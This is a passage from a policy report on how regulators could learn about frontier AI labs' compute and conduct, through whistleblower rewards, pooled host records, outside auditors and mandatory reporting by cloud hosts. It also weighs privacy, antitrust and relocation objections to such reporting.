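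Workers have more reason to report if they are rewarded as well as protected. *Money Laundering and Whistleblowers* (Spagnolo and Nyreröd, 2021) draws on American experience to consider paying people who bring supervisors especially valuable information about severe failures at banks. Egan and Heim suggest rewards for tips about hosts that break a know-your-customer rule. US securities regulators pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected in cases worth more than $1 million. California's SB 53 caps a lab's penalty for each violation at $1 million, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000. That might persuade a freelance grader to report, but probably not an engineer who owns millions of dollars of a lab's shares.

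Rewards attract weak tips as well as good ones, especially since most workers see only fragments of a project. Officials then have to pay people to sort the tips.

Aviation offers a less punitive model for reporting problems that are dangerous but lawful. Since 1976, American pilots have sent reports of near misses to NASA, which does not license pilots. NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report. A similar body for AI could tell the public that graders at several vendors had noticed the same problem. The law would have to override NDAs for such reports, and there are so few labs that removing a name might not hide the source.

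#### A trusted body that pools records

In this arrangement, hosts send their records to one independent body, which combines them and publishes only totals. This is the best way to handle a run divided among several hosts. In the earlier example, a lab used 25,000 chips at each of four hosts for 90 days. Each host would report 54 million chip-hours, and the body would see 216 million under one verified name. The body could alert the regulator privately if the combined figure passed a legal threshold.

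Hosts would have to send records of customers well below that threshold, or the body would never see the parts of a workload split among several hosts. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, each of the four hosts would calculate 7.8 × 10^25 operations, enough to set off Egan and Heim's 50% warning. If the lab used eight hosts, each would calculate only 3.9 × 10^25, too few to set off the warning.

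With so few labs, publishing a total can reveal roughly how many chips one of them uses. Suppose five labs use 500,000, 300,000, 100,000, 60,000 and 40,000 chips, and the body publishes the total of one million. The second-largest lab can subtract its own chips and work out that the leader has at most 700,000, which is 40% too high. If the three smallest labs had only 10,000 chips between them, the same subtraction would give 510,000, which is only 2% too high. Statistical agencies often withhold a total if one contributor could use it to estimate another's figure too closely. A body that withheld totals when such an estimate would be within 10% of the true figure would publish the total in the first case but not the second.

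The body would need secure systems and staff who could match customers' identities across hosts. It would also be an obvious target for thieves, as Mercor was, so it should collect chip-hours and identities but nothing about what the models do. If Google's own chips are missing from the total it publishes, that total could mislead people more than having no total would.

### Outside auditors under the White House accord

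The accord of September 2026 relies on auditors instead. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The commitments are voluntary, and the companies hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's plants did under the old system. These auditors may still report honestly, because they have reputations to protect and the public will read their work more closely than anyone read the reports on Gujarat's plants. But the legal scholars Eckstein and Shapira find that outside compliance experts are rarely held accountable when a company's compliance fails, so an auditor who misses something may lose very little. If the government wants to borrow from Gujarat, the January standards would be a good place to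 require that auditors be paid from a common pool and that other auditors occasionally repeat their checks.

Nvidia, one of the accord's six signatories, supplies the others. An audit that covered only how Nvidia tests its own models would miss most of what overseers want to know. Officials should ask for the audit to cover how Nvidia vets resellers and follows up signs of diversion. Amazon and Microsoft, the two largest cloud hosts, did not sign, so the accord gives overseers little access to the records of companies that rent computing to labs.

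An auditor can also make other parties less careful. Tuch (2017) points out in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* that several gatekeepers often work on the same transaction and leave gaps in what they cover. A host might assume that the lab's auditor had checked a training run, while the auditor assumed that the host would have flagged anything odd. Standards should specify what each must check.

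### Objections to mandatory reporting

#### Privacy and the Constitution

Labs keep valuable secrets on rented machines, and hosts promise not to look at those secrets. Lu examines how far the US government could go without violating the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, or the First, which limits the government's power to compel speech.

Lu's answer depends mainly on what the host has to report. The Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) that people have no protected privacy in the phone numbers they dial, because the phone company records them for its own business. She thinks usage logs and the amount of computing purchased will probably be treated the same way. Encrypted code and training data are different because the customer has deliberately kept them from everyone, including the host. The Court has also become more protective of digital records since 1979,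 so even the treatment of usage logs isn't completely certain.

Courts are lenient about compelled disclosures that are purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. The number of chip-hours would very likely qualify, but an opinion about whether a customer's model could help hackers might not. Lu thinks a general order to build a way around encryption would probably be unconstitutional.

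Legislators can meet most of this objection by asking for identities, chip types, dates and hours. That also avoids the Prodigy problem, since a host can't avoid knowing what it bills for. Lu acknowledges, however, that the information easiest to collect lawfully may not be the most closely related to danger. A record of 200 million chip-hours is a reason to question the lab, but the answer has to come from the lab or an evaluator.

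#### Leaks between rivals

A rule requiring hosts to share information about their customers could reveal Anthropic's computing plans to its competitor Google, and the sharing could break competition law. Egan and Heim want hosts to share enough to catch customers who split their orders between hosts. They note that US agencies have said a well-designed scheme for sharing information about cyber threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and they recommend similar guidance for AI.

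A safer design has each host report to the regulator or the pooling body and receive nothing back about other hosts' customers. Where two hosts must compare customer lists, they can use private set intersection, which reveals only the customers they share. A careless official could still leak the reports, so the law should also penalise leaks by the people who receive them.

#### Labs that move or do the work themselves

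If US hosts have to report, labs may rent from hosts in countries with looser rules. Egan and Heim take this risk seriously and warn that the US could eventually weaken its own cloud industry by acting alone. In the short run, a lab would struggle to find hundreds of thousands of spare chips anywhere, and US companies own most of the world's large data centres. The US could also require foreign hosts to accept the same rules as a condition of buying chips. In the long run, no alternative works as well as agreement among governments. In banking, an international body has set standards since 1989 and still publishes lists of countries that fall short.

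A reporting rule also has to cover labs' own data centres, or it would give labs a reason to build them. Executive Order 14110 sensibly required owners to report any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, about 100,000 H100s, whether or not they rented it out. A new law could do the same and require owners to report their own chip-hours. Inspectors could compare these figures against power and cooling.

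The objection holds for data vendors, because a lab that disliked a reporting duty on Surge AI or Mercor could hire graders directly within weeks. Voluntary reports and protected workers will reveal less than a duty would in theory, but they are less likely to make labs move the work where overseers can't see it.

#### Entrenchment of large hosts

A compliance department that Amazon can easily afford may be too expensive for a new host with 200 staff. Heim and colleagues expect the effect on competition to be limited, because the rules would apply only to hosts with enough chips for frontier work and to customers whose projects cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Their argument is reasonable on cost, since a company that can buy 50,000 chips can pay a few people to check identities.

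The more serious worry is that oversight duties could give suppliers too much power. Van Loo warns in *The New Gatekeepers* that badly designed laws requiring large firms to police the companies they deal with can give those firms broad, unaccountable authority. A host with its own models could use safety checks to demand a rival's plans or delay the rival's training. So the host should report facts and leave decisions to officials. It should cut off a customer only when a regulator orders it to or the law clearly forbids the sale, and the customer should be able to appeal.

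### Match the arrangement to the question

The table is mainly for officials and legislators, because journalists, investors and researchers cannot impose a legal duty. In practice, those groups have to rely on public statements, workers and any totals that a pooling body publishes. Where the recommended source is an evaluator, it should report to a government body as well as to the public, so that findings a lab redacts from the public version still reach the government.

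| Question | Arrangement | Who reports what | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which companies supply a lab, and on what scale? | Voluntary public statements, checked against company filings | Suppliers announce contracts and regular figures | Exaggeration and missing bad news |
| How much computing does one lab use? | Legal duty, with pooled records | Hosts, and labs that own data centres, report chip-hours by customer | Shell companies and unreported sites |
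| How fast is the whole industry's computing growing? | Trusted body that publishes totals | The same companies send the same records | One lab's figure is too easy to work out |
| Have controlled chips reached barred buyers? | Legal duty | Chipmakers, resellers and hosts report buyers, locations and signs of diversion | Officials do not act on the reports |
| What abilities is a lab training for? | Confidential reports and protected workers | Vendors and graders describe what rubrics reward | Vendors fear losing customers, and graders are easy to identify |
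| How do unreleased models behave? | Confidential reports by evaluators paid from a common pool | Evaluators report test results and what the lab withheld | The lab limits access |
| Has a model caused an incident inside the lab? | Protected workers, alongside the lab's own legal duty | Staff and embedded evaluators report dates and events | The witness has no legal protection |
| Do safeguards match the lab's promises? | Confidential reports by evaluators paid from a common pool | Evaluators report which promised steps the lab took | Nobody has agreed what counts as adequate |
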